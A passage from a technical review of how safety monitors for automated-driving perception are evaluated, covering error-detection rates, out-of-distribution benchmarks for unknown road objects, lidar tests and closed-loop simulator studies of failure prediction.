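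Guérin and colleagues reduced the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box missed from 25% to 23% by fitting it only to training images that the network classified correctly. About 32% of its warnings were false. This is different from the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that trigger a warning, which can't be calculated without knowing what share of outputs were correct in each scenario. For the other monitors, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best results on the test data, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors those monitors would miss with a threshold fixed in advance.

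### Measuring the benefit and cost of a monitor

Some of the same researchers proposed a way to make such results comparable. Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures. Let *R*_S be the expected safety of the system from an input onwards and *R*_M its expected progress with its mission. For a network *f*, a monitor *m* and an ideal network *f*\* that is always right, the measures are the averages over all inputs of:

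- Safety Gain (SG) = *R*_S(*f*, *m*) − *R*_S(*f*)
- Residual Hazard (RH) = *R*_S(*f*\*) − *R*_S(*f*, *m*)
- Availability Cost (AC) = *R*_M(*f*) − *R*_M(*f*, *m*)

SG and RH add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. In the simplest version, every unflagged error costs one unit of safety and every false alarm one unit of progress. The measures then become shares of all inputs, and the two rates follow:

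missed-warning rate = RH / (SG + RH)

false alarm rate = AC / (1 − SG − RH)

Guerin and colleagues tested monitors on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, using images with altered lighting. One monitor flagged images that produced unusual values in the classifier's features. Their results imply that it missed 77% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 23%, which is no better than flagging 23% of the images at random. A monitor based on a separate autoencoder missed 43% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 45%, while random flagging at the same rate would have missed 55%.

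The general definitions also allow weighting errors by their consequences. In a simulated braking scenario, a monitor caught 76% of the detection errors but prevented only half the accidents.

### One threshold as the images get worse

Dario and colleagues used these measures on their runway detector. Although the detector is for aviation, the experiment directly tests whether warnings rise with errors, because the thresholds stayed fixed while the images got worse. They applied five kinds of distortion at three strengths to 2,212 test images and tested two of the monitors from the first section. One checks image properties. The other, a version of Outside-the-Box, works near the network's output and checks the logits of each detected runway.

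The table shows the missed-warning rate followed by the false alarm rate, both calculated from the published measures.

| Images | Images with errors | Logit monitor | Image-property monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 20% | 80% / 8% | 80% / 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 79% / 10% | 63% / 41% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 78% / 12% | 24% / 79% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 84% / 18% | 84% / 22% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 62% | 79% / 40% | 0% / 100% |
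| Heavy noise | 82% | 94% / 46% | 0% / 100% |

Medium frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, almost doubled the share of images with errors, but the image-property monitor flagged 19% of all images with and without the blur. Heavy noise quadrupled the network's error rate, while the share of images that the logit monitor flagged rose only from 11% to 13%. Under this noise, the logit monitor flagged 46% of the correct outputs and 6% of the wrong ones, so outputs with a warning were more likely to be right than those without. This is probably because the monitor examines only detected runways, and has no logits to check if noise keeps the network from drawing any box.

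The image-property monitor had the opposite problem and rejected every image with heavy noise or heavy defocus blur. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates on distorted images acceptable because such distortions are relatively rare. That is reasonable for a broken camera, but a false alarm rate of 41% would be far too high for the example safety case, whose ODD includes light fog. The developer would have to exclude fog from the ODD or find a monitor that can tell harmless fog from harmful fog.

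Knowing the weather may not be enough to predict a detector's errors, even on real driving images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) tested monitors that predict when an object detector will overlook something, using BDD100K, a large collection of images from American and Israeli roads. The monitors received the weather, type of road scene, time of day, and measures of brightness, contrast and blur. A simple statistical classifier missed about 61% of the errors at a false alarm rate of about 40%, which is no better than chance. A decision tree did slightly better, missing about 53% at a false alarm rate of about 35%. These rates are approximate because the published measures imply a different share of errors for different monitors, even though the images and the detector were the same.

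Salvi and colleagues proposed a monitor that groups similar driving conditions and learns a readable rule for each group. It raised few false alarms, about 2% to 3%, but missed about 96% of the errors. They also scored it on just the errors that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. These affected about 0.5% of the images, roughly a dozen, and the monitor caught none of them. They conclude that the monitor can improve safety, and attribute the small gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. That exclusion may well help, but these results don't support using the monitor as an additional safeguard. The comparison included no uncertainty score or novelty detector, so it is unknown whether one would have caught more of the same errors.

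### New cities, countries and cameras

When the place changes, the camera and labelling rules often change too. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested three segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on images from three other datasets. Their monitor applied the Mahalanobis distance to the network's output for each pixel and rejected pixels whose distance exceeded a threshold.

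They measured risk as 1 minus the IoU of the remaining pixels, and coverage as the share of pixels that remained. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with at least half the pixels covered. The ranges below are for the three networks.

| Test images | IoU before rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation set: other cities, same source | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
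| KITTI-360 validation set: Karlsruhe, wider images | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2: south-eastern Germany, finer labels | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0–43% |
| BDD100K: United States | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | under 1% |
| BDD100K: Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | under 1% |

The networks made more errors on the other collections, and the monitor also became worse at separating errors from correct pixels. At an AUROC of 0.54, the distance is hardly better than chance. A developer who measured the missed-warning rate on Cityscapes and multiplied it by a higher error rate for American roads would still underestimate the silent errors, because the missed-warning rate would probably rise too.

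A new city alone seems to make little difference. AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.04 between the training images and the validation cities. It fell by a further 0.09 to 0.16 on KITTI-360, which was recorded in Karlsruhe, although Karlsruhe is close to the Cityscapes cities and the labelling style is the same. The different camera is a plausible cause. A2D2's finer label classes may have caused some reasonable outputs to be counted as errors, and some BDD100K cameras didn't point straight ahead. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make the comparison unfair, so the table can't show how much of the decline comes from roads that look different.

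For one of the networks, stricter thresholds raised the risk on several datasets because the monitor rejected a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones. This network had the highest IoU on Cityscapes, but another did better on every other dataset. Even with the best network, keeping half the pixels on BDD100K required accepting a risk of 28.6%.

These results are probably optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues spread 60 candidate thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in each image. They note that this isn't feasible while driving and gives the monitor's optimal performance. They report AUROC and coverage but not the missed-warning rate at a fixed false alarm rate, which would show how a threshold set on Cityscapes performs elsewhere. A manufacturer that puts the same network and monitor in a car with a different camera would need to measure that rate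 again, using labelled errors from the new camera.

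## Experiments on unknown objects in road scenes

A perception network may have no class for a deer, a lost pallet or an overturned trailer, in which case any class it assigns will be wrong. This problem differs from bad weather and new cameras, which change how familiar objects look. Since 2016, researchers have collected images of unknown objects to test whether novelty detectors flag them. The best scores on some of these collections are now almost perfect, but most scores are calculated over pixels rather than objects, and readers need to do some arithmetic to work out what they would mean in a moving car.

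### How the benchmarks are built and scored

Most tests use a segmentation network trained on the 19 classes of Cityscapes. The testers run it on images containing something outside those classes, and the detector should give the pixels of that object higher scores than all the others. These are the main collections:

| Benchmark | Year | Images | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2016 | Street scenes from Germany, with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes | Small obstacles such as boxes and pallets |
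| Fishyscapes | 2019 | One part reuses Lost and Found, the other ("Static") has artificially inserted objects | Small obstacles in the first part, other objects such as animals in the second |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC), AnomalyTrack | 2021 | Photographs from the web | Larger objects anywhere in the scene, such as animals and unusual vehicles |
| SMIYC, ObstacleTrack | 2021 | Forward views of the road | Small obstacles on the road surface |
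| OoDIS | 2025 | Images from SMIYC and Fishyscapes | The same objects, labelled one by one |
| ISSU | 2025 | A large collection with its own training images | Obstacles and other anomalies |

The pixel tests mostly use two measures. One is FPR95, as defined in the first section but counted over pixels instead of images. The other is average precision (AP), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown-object pixels that the detector flags. A perfect detector has an AP of 100%.

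OoDIS scores whole objects. The detector has to outline or box each unknown object, and a detection counts only if it overlaps sufficiently with the labelled object. The main score is average precision (AP), averaged over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

### Pixel scores and how far they carry over

Simple scores do badly on these images. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, below 15 out of 100 on AnomalyTrack and below 12 on ObstacleTrack. SynBoost, a more elaborate method from 2021, still had an FPR95 of 62% on AnomalyTrack.

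Recent methods do far better. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 0.04% and an AP of 95.5% on ObstacleTrack, the best results in its comparison. The method, also called SAFe, models the density of features from large pretrained networks, then averages the scores within outlines drawn by SAM3, a general segmentation model. On AnomalyTrack, the best method in the same comparison was UNO (2024), with an FPR95 of 2.0% and an AP of 96.3%.

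Delić and colleagues also list results on ISSU for networks trained on Cityscapes. Their table compares FPR95 on SMIYC with FPR95 on ISSU's temporal subset.

| Method | SMIYC obstacles | ISSU obstacles | SMIYC anomalies | ISSU anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 4.1% | 96.4% |
| UNO | 0.2% | 90.5% | 2.0% | 92.4% |
| RbA | 0.1% | 87.9% | 4.6% | 91.6% |
| PixOOD | 0.3% | 10.8% | 54.3% | 80.7% |
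| SAFe | 0.04% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 20.4% |

On ObstacleTrack, all five methods look ready for use, but on ISSU's obstacles, three of them have to flag about 90% or more of the familiar pixels to catch 95% of the unknown ones. UNO's AP there was still 49%, so it finds many of the obstacles. It fails on the hardest unknown pixels, which get such low scores that the threshold has to drop below the scores of nearly all other pixels in the image.

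EAM, UNO and RbA all judge an image region by region. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that such methods can miss small unknown objects. All the pixels of a missed object then get low scores, which probably explains much of the collapse. Unfamiliar cameras and streets can't explain all of it, because even after training on ISSU's own images, UNO's FPR95 was 92% and EAM's was 96%. The same training did help RbA, whose FPR95 fell to 34%.

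SAFe performs best, but it has two problems. First, it takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 100 km/h travels 214 metres in that time. This is too slow for a braking monitor, though SAFe could still search recorded drives for gaps in the training data. Second, the step that suppresses false alarms may also suppress warnings about a few real obstacles. SAFe uses SAM3 to find road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives everything in those areas the lowest score in the image. On the validation images from Lost and Found, this step raised AP from 77% to 81% but also raised FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0%, probably because SAM3 labelled some obstacles as road.

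### From pixels to whole objects

Pixel-level metrics give large objects more weight. In a test set with one trailer of 96,000 pixels and ten crates of 400 pixels each, a detector that flags only the trailer would catch 96% of the unknown pixels and have a perfect FPR95, but it would miss ten of the eleven objects.

SAFe's AP is 95.5% for pixels on the ObstacleTrack images, but 41.7% on OoDIS, which labels the same kind of obstacle individually. Part of the drop comes from the strict overlap requirements, since AP rises to 66.7% when an overlap of 50% is enough. A vehicle doesn't need an exact outline to brake for a crate, so 66.7% is the fairer figure, but it is still far below 95.5%.

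Small objects cause most of the difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) breaks down its OoDIS results by object size, using the standard limits for small (under 32 by 32 pixels) and large (over 96 by 96) objects. The ranges cover three versions of the detector.

| OoDIS test set | AP, small | AP, medium | AP, large |
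|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 39–47% | 70–76% | 76–90% |
| RoadAnomaly | 3–7% | 11–16% | 61–64% |
| Fishyscapes | 18–20% | 58–67% | 53–61% |

At the scale of the earlier pedestrian, who covers 110 by 35 pixels at 30 metres, a half-metre crate 60 metres ahead is about 16 pixels wide. A car braking hard from 100 km/h needs roughly 55 metres to stop. The crate is therefore in the worst column of the table when a warning would still give the car room to stop.

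### What the usual test of object detectors leaves out

Most published methods for finding unknown objects with an object detector score only the boxes the detector has already drawn, so, as described earlier, they cannot flag an object that has no box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard benchmark for these methods hides the consequences.

In that benchmark, researchers train a detector on BDD100K, the driving dataset, or on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. They then run it on photographs from COCO and Open Images that supposedly contain none of the known classes. Every box the detector draws on these photographs counts as an error to flag, and AUROC and FPR95 measure how well the scores separate these boxes from those on familiar images.

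Montoya and colleagues found three faults:

- Some of the "unknown" photographs contain people and dining tables, which are known classes. A correct box around a person then counts as an error.
- Images without any box drop out of the calculation. For one detector trained on BDD100K, this removed 59% of the images from Open Images.
- Nobody checks whether a box lies on the unknown object. If the detector ignores a herd of camels and labels something else in the picture as a car, flagging that false car earns full marks.

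Suppose 100 photographs each show one unknown object, and the detector draws a box around the object in only 41 of them. If the monitor gives all 41 boxes higher scores than any box around a familiar object, AUROC is 1, even though at least 59 of the 100 unknown objects trigger no warning.

To repair the benchmark, Montoya and colleagues removed by hand the images that contained known classes. For Pascal VOC, they sorted the rest into images of "near" objects, such as a fox when the detector knows dogs, and images of "far" ones. They call the photographs used with BDD100K "farther" because these look least like the training images. They also count how many labelled unknown objects the system flags as unknown, how many it mistakes for a known class and how many it misses.

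With each threshold set so that 95% of familiar detections pass, the systems flagged about 14% of the unknown objects that resemble known classes. Among the less similar objects, monitors based on the network's outputs flagged about 3%, and monitors based on its internal features flagged about 9%. AUROC and FPR95 did not show this drop. In image classification, unknown classes are harder to flag when they resemble known ones. The opposite is true in object detection, because detectors draw boxes around a fox more readily than around an object unlike anything in the training data.

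The 3% and 9% figures come from detectors trained on roads and tested on everyday photographs, so they may not hold for a pallet on a motorway. They also depend on the detector's cut-off for drawing boxes. Developers could lower it, but the detector would then draw more false boxes. Counting unknown objects also requires complete labels, because if an annotator missed an unknown object, detecting it counts as a false alarm.

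Ilyas and colleagues provide the missing comparison on road scenes, testing three methods that used the same source images. VOS, a well-known method, trains a detector to doubt boxes with unusual features. The second method is a plain detector with every box relabelled as "unknown". Their own method, SynOE-OD, adds "unknown" to the detector as an extra class and trains it on street scenes with artificial outliers.

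| Test set | Unknown objects | Missed by VOS | Missed by plain detector | Missed by SynOE-OD | False boxes from SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 97% | 75% | 15% | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60% | 39% | 43% | 1,222 |
| Lost and Found | 1,928 | 83% | 71% | 35% | 2,565 |

The plain detector misses fewer objects than SynOE-OD on RoadAnomaly, but it produces 6,772 false boxes. VOS does worst everywhere, as expected, because it trains the detector to judge boxes but not to locate them. In the official OoDIS comparison, SynOE-OD improved on the best earlier method, with its versions reaching an AP of up to 57.6% on RoadObstacle (against 48.5%), 29.4% on RoadAnomaly (against 22.7%) and 39.2% on Fishyscapes (against 22.7%). It also gives the planner a box to avoid rather than only a warning. However, between half and three-quarters of its "unknown" boxes in the table are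 false.

### How the choice of objects changes the result

Detectors overlook unknown objects partly because they are trained to treat anything without a label as background. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by leaving 2,741 of their artificial outliers in the training images but deleting the labels. AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26% to 20% for one detector and from 29% to 20% for another. Ordinary training images must also contain many unlabelled objects, so normal training probably has the same effect.

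Longer training on the known classes also made detection of unknown objects worse. Over four rounds, AP on known objects rose from about 34% to 41%, while AP on the unknown objects in Lost and Found fell from 36% to 28%. A developer who stops training when the ordinary test score peaks therefore gets a worse detector of unknown objects than one who stops earlier.

The usual countermeasure is to train on pasted objects. Hölle and colleagues cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them into Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions. They then trained a plain classifier to distinguish the features of pasted objects from those of the street. Its FPR95 was 1.2% on Fishyscapes Static, which also contains inserted objects, but 6.6% on Lost and Found, which contains real boxes and pallets. When they changed the training so that the classifier expressed less confidence where it had little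 evidence, FPR95 on Lost and Found fell to 1.2%. Training on pasted objects can therefore help a detector find real ones, but testing on pasted objects is a poor way to measure how well it does so.

Errors in artificial objects can also ruin the training. Ilyas and colleagues used an image generator that often draws a new car when asked to replace a car with a penguin. They had a second model check each picture, correct the boxes and restore any car that had been replaced with another car. Training with the uncorrected boxes gave an average precision (AP) of 1.3% on RoadObstacle, compared with 46.9% with the corrected ones.

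Test objects may not be unknown to a detector if it was trained on the same kinds of object. Ilyas and colleagues trained on 90 kinds of outlier suggested by ChatGPT, 20 of which also occur in the test sets. They removed those 20 and retrained, then did the same with 20 kinds that don't occur in the tests. For the Grounding DINO detector, AP on Lost and Found fell from 29.2% to 25.6% in the first case and to 25.1% in the second. The loss therefore seems to come from training on fewer kinds of outlier, not from removing the kinds that appear in the tests.

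That check covers only the added outliers. One of their detectors started from a version trained on COCO, which has labelled boxes for sheep, cows and horses, and Grounding DINO started from even larger collections. A sheep on the road in RoadAnomaly is therefore outside the list of driving classes, but the network has already been trained on sheep. The test is still fair, since a carmaker can use the same pretrained networks. But the score then applies to objects that are common in photographs, and the detectors may do less well on a newly designed delivery robot.

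Image classification has the same problem on a larger scale. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial images, lists known classes that were included by mistake in out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet, such as hayfields when "hay" is a class and aeroplanes in pictures of the sky. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) had experts check 655 images against every similar-looking ImageNet class to make sure that none applied. No combination of classifier and detector they tried got FPR95 below 51% on these images. None of the road collections above has a published check of this kind, so their scores may be too favourable as well.

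An unknown object can also have known parts. Hölle and colleagues note that their method leaves tyres and parts of trailers unflagged because vehicles in Cityscapes also have them. A monitor like this would flag only some patches of the overturned trailer. Those patches may be enough for a warning, but a rule that ignores small patches could discard them.

### LiDAR tests

Unknown objects remain hard to detect with lidar, even though it measures the shape and distance of an obstacle whether or not the network has a class for it. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that scans are sparse and incomplete, their density varies with distance, and the same object looks different from each side, which blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar shapes.

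The test data are also weaker than for cameras. *Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) criticises the two common ways to get unknown objects. Some researchers copy the points of a foreign object into a recorded scan. This changes the strength of the reflections around the object, and a detector may respond to that change instead of the object's shape. Others treat some rare classes of an existing dataset as unknown, which limits the test to those classes and leaves less variety for training.

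Kösel and colleagues took the second route with nuScenes, a driving dataset of 1,000 scenes. They treated nine classes as unknown and trained only on scenes without them. As reported earlier, 37% of unknown objects passed as known, but this figure includes only objects for which the lidar detector drew a box. If the detector missed any, the share of all unknown objects that went unflagged must be higher.

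### From benchmark scores to an hour of driving

At ten frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate per frame means 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Nobody has set an acceptable rate for road vehicles, but if a manufacturer tolerates one needless braking per 100 hours, the monitor can flag at most one ordinary frame in 3.6 million.

None of the benchmark scores can be converted directly into this unit. SAFe's FPR95 of 0.04% amounts to about 800 pixels in a frame of two million. The same FPR95 could come from an 800-pixel false obstacle in every frame or an 80,000-pixel one in every hundredth frame. The monitor would raise 3.6 million times too many alarms in the first case and 36,000 times too many in the second.

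For detectors, the rate applies to each object. Montoya and colleagues used a threshold that flags 5% of detections of known objects. If a typical frame shows ten known objects, that gives 18,000 flagged boxes an hour.

The missing false-alarm rate would be fairly easy to measure. A developer could replay recordings of ordinary driving and check every alarm, without labelling anything else. To support a limit of one false alarm per 100 hours with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to run for about 300 hours without a false alarm. All 7,767 images of the FindMeIfYouCan benchmark would make only 13 minutes of video. Slow methods would be harder to test this way. SAFe, for example, would need over two and a half years on a single graphics card to process the 300 hours.

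Smoothing over time helps if false alarms are brief. The table shows how many consecutive flagged frames the vehicle must wait for to limit false alarms to one per 100 hours, given a monitor that flags 5% of ordinary frames. This number depends on how often a false alarm in one frame continues into the next.

| Chance that a false alarm continues into the next frame | Frames required in a row | Delay | Distance at 100 km/h |
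|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no connection between frames) | 6 | 0.6 s | 17 m |
| 50% | 18 | 1.8 s | 50 m |
| 90% | 94 | 9.4 s | 261 m |

Smoothing looks like a solution only in the first row, which is also the least realistic. Camera noise may vanish after one frame, but a shadow or a drawing on the road stays in view until the car has passed it. Its position also changes as a real obstacle's would, so tracking can't easily separate the two.

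A real obstacle has to produce the same unbroken run of warnings. If a monitor flags an obstacle in 85% of frames, independently each time, it takes 1.1 seconds on average to flag six frames in a row. If it flags the obstacle in 57% of frames, it takes 6.5 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 182 metres. A looser rule, such as six of the last ten frames, shortens this delay but lets more false alarms through. Delić and colleagues leave consistency over time to future work, and none of these benchmark papers reports false alarms per hour, with or without smoothing.

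Restricting warnings to the vehicle's path would also reduce false alarms. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, point out that an unusual object far from the drivable area need not matter. AnomalyTrack gives credit for finding a deer in a field, where braking would be pointless. Taha and colleagues train a detector on simulated scenes to label each object harmful or harmless depending on whether it lies in a zone ahead of the car, regardless of what it is. The zone's length is the distance the car travels in two seconds plus a fixed minimum, and the zone turns with the steering. At 100 km/h it reaches about 56 metres plus that minimum, which fits the braking distance. However, the method ignores the movement of other objects, so a deer running towards the lane would count as harmless until it entered the zone.

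None of these studies reports what share of unknown objects goes unflagged at one false alarm per 100 hours, or at any other rate a driver would tolerate. The closest figures come from much looser thresholds. The method of Kösel and colleagues left 37% of the boxed unknown objects unflagged while flagging one known object in 20. In the tests by Montoya and colleagues, 91% to 97% of the farther objects went unflagged at the same false alarm rate per object. SynOE-OD missed 15% to 43% of the unknown objects in road images, with one to three false boxes for every object it found. Raising a threshold to remove false alarms cannot increase the number of objects caught in a given image, so these detectors would miss at least the same shares of objects on the same test images at a stricter threshold.

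## Closed-loop tests of whether warnings come in time

On a single-image benchmark, a detector gets full credit for flagging an obstacle even if the car would hit it half a second later. In a closed-loop test, the software's output controls the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position determines the next camera image. Small errors can therefore build up into a crash, and testers can measure the time between a warning and the crash to determine whether the warning came early enough to be useful. All the experiments below took place in simulators.

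### How early a warning has to come

If the fallback is a full stop, the car keeps moving while the monitor confirms the warning, while the computer and brakes respond, and while the car brakes. The obstacle must be at least this far away when the monitor first flags it:

D = v · (n/f + t) + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, n the number of consecutive flagged frames the monitor waits for, f the frame rate, t the response time of the computer and brakes, and a the deceleration.

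For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) has a camera that delivers ten frames a second. The monitor takes six frames to confirm a warning, the response takes 0.3 seconds, and the car brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The car covers 17 metres during confirmation, 8 metres during the response and 55 metres while braking. The first flagged frame therefore has to come 80 metres before the obstacle, or 2.9 seconds before impact at the original speed. The table shows how the result changes with these assumptions.

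| Speed | Deceleration | Frames in a row | Distance at first flagged frame | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 7 m/s² | 6 | 25 m | 1.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 7 m/s² | 6 | 80 m | 2.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 7 m/s² | 18 | 113 m | 4.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 4 m/s² (slippery road) | 6 | 121 m | 4.4 s |
| 130 km/h | 7 m/s² | 6 | 126 m | 3.5 s |

At 80 metres, the half-metre crate from the previous section would be only 12 pixels wide. If the monitor first flags it at 60 metres, the car can stop in time only if its speed is at most about 84 km/h, or 67 km/h on the slippery road. Driving more slowly can therefore give the car enough room to stop without any change to the monitor.

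### Predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

SelfOracle is a monitor meant to predict crashes and departures from the road several seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested it in Udacity's driving simulator with three driving networks. Each network computed a steering angle directly from camera images, without first identifying objects, and was trained on human driving in sunshine at up to 30 mph.

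Each network drove two laps of each of three tracks under each of eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. The conditions were normal driving, rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The effects strengthened and weakened over 60 seconds, so the cars drove through both mild and severe versions.

SelfOracle uses an autoencoder trained on normal driving and averages its reconstruction error over recent frames. Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution (a curve for positive values with a long right tail) to the errors from normal driving. They set the threshold at the value that only 5% or 1% of these errors should exceed.

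The warnings did not affect the driving. Stocco and Calzana scored them afterwards on recordings, and a warning counted only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. That is ample time to stop from 30 mph. The best type of autoencoder at the looser setting gave these results:

| Intended false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal driving | False alarms in altered conditions |
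|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results give 4.6%. The rates apply to three-second windows, so 4.6% means roughly 55 false alarms an hour in normal driving. The stricter setting reduces this to about two an hour, but SelfOracle then misses 44% of the failures.

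Stocco and Calzana also report that predictions remained good six seconds before a failure, but they advise caution. The tracks had unusual weather almost all the time, so a monitor that reacts to bad weather would often warn well before a failure without detecting anything about the failure itself. SelfOracle flagged 77% of the windows before failures and only 12% of the others in altered conditions, so its warnings weren't random. But it may have detected when the weather became severe rather than when the car was about to leave the road.

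An autoencoder whose only input is the image also can't account for which network is driving. SelfOracle would give the same image the same score for all three networks, although one had 121 scored failures and another had 209.

ThirdEye treats unusual attention maps from the driving network itself as a warning sign. These maps show which parts of an image most influence the network's output. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) reported in *ThirdEye* that the method predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead.

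Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both monitors with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on recordings of 265 failures in the same simulator. One group of failures came from severe weather and darkness, another from milder rain, fog and snow, and a third from driving networks with deliberately introduced training faults that failed in sunshine.

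The table shows the share of failures that each monitor predicted one, two and three seconds ahead, averaged over the three groups. The last column shows the share of each monitor's warnings that were correct at three seconds.

| Monitor | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Correct warnings at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% |
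| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

ThirdEye averaged 88% over the three lead times, compared with 98% in the original paper. Grewal and colleagues attribute changes in the older monitors' results to a different time window, which they calculated from each recording's actual frame rate, whereas the earlier work used a fixed 15 frames. The percentages therefore depend partly on how testers define "in time".

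The one-second column is of little use for a fallback that stops the car. At 30 mph, a car one second from the failure has 13 metres left but needs 17 metres to respond and brake, even if the monitor acts on a single frame. At ten frames a second, two seconds leave time to confirm the warning over seven frames, and three seconds leave time for 17 frames. But Grewal and colleagues used the highest score in each window, so one suspicious frame was enough for a warning. A monitor that waited for several suspicious frames in a row would probably predict fewer failures.

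Three seconds before failure, the ensemble of 50 predicted every failure in severe weather but only 70% in milder weather, where the ensemble of ten predicted 79%. A developer who tested only in heavy snow and darkness would have missed the drop in milder weather.

SelfOracle did worst on the faulty networks. It predicted 82% of their failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, probably because the road and weather looked familiar until the car began to drift. The ensemble of 50 still predicted 81% three seconds ahead. This is surprising because Grewal and colleagues didn't build the ensemble from the networks that had driven the car. They trained new, sound networks and ran them on the existing recordings. The members' disagreement therefore can't have come from the faults in the driving network. It must have come from something in the images, perhaps signs that the car was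 already off its usual line.

A monitor may have less to detect when a car overlooks a trailer than when it steers badly. Bad steering soon produces unusual camera images, but a car that has overlooked a trailer may continue straight in its lane, with nothing unusual in view except the trailer.

The ensembles' low false alarm rate is also uncertain. The dataset included only three normal drives, and Grewal and colleagues used these to set the thresholds. In one place they say they counted false alarms on normal drives, but in another they say they measured the share of correct warnings in altered conditions. They also report each method at the setting that worked best in the comparison, so the results are optimistic.

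An ensemble of five networks took only 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 13.6 for 32 dropout passes through one network and 17.7 for the ensemble of 50. The ensemble of five is faster than the dropout passes provided that there is enough memory. These times don't carry over to a road vehicle's detector, because the networks were very small and the images were 80 by 160 pixels.

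### A driving agent that knows when its perception is wrong

None of these monitors intervened in the driving. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested a driving agent that could act on warnings. They gave it a perfect warning signal, so any remaining failures would come from how the agent used the signal.

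In the driving simulator CARLA, the agent had to follow two vehicles that braked periodically along a straight road for 150 metres. It controlled only the accelerator and brake. The agent received a simplified overhead view, from which the researchers sometimes removed one or more nearby vehicles. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a numerical reward).

Grabowsky and colleagues trained three agents and tested each in 60 runs with a changing mixture of correct and incomplete views:

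| Agent | Runs completed | Average speed (metres per step) | Average distance to vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with correct views only | 0% | 0.096 | 23 m |
| Trained with incomplete views, no signal | 58% | 0.035 | 38 m |
| Trained with incomplete views and a signal | 33% | 0.049 | 29 m |

The first agent always hit the vehicle ahead when that vehicle was invisible throughout the run. The second learned to drive slowly and keep its distance because it could never detect whether the view was complete. The third received a signal that identified exactly which vehicles were missing, yet its completion rate was 25 percentage points lower than the second's.

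Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent adapts to the situation and is generally faster while accounting for risks. It did adapt, keeping a larger distance when the vehicle ahead was missing from its view and closing up when the view was correct. But the completion rates don't support the claim that it handled the risks well. A run could fail because of a collision or because time ran out. The time limit was 7,500 steps and the informed agent's runs averaged 2,516, so at most about a third of them can have timed out, and many of its failed runs must have ended in collisions.

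The reward may explain why the agent used the signal to drive faster. The agent received three to five points for each metre of progress, with more for early progress, and a collision took away 50 points and the chance of further rewards. A different reward might have produced safer driving. Another training run might have too, because the comparison appears to use only one trained agent of each kind. Still, a correct warning did not make this agent safer than one that was always cautious. A safety case therefore needs evidence about what the vehicle does after a warning, as well as evidence about the monitor.

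### Always keeping a safe exit

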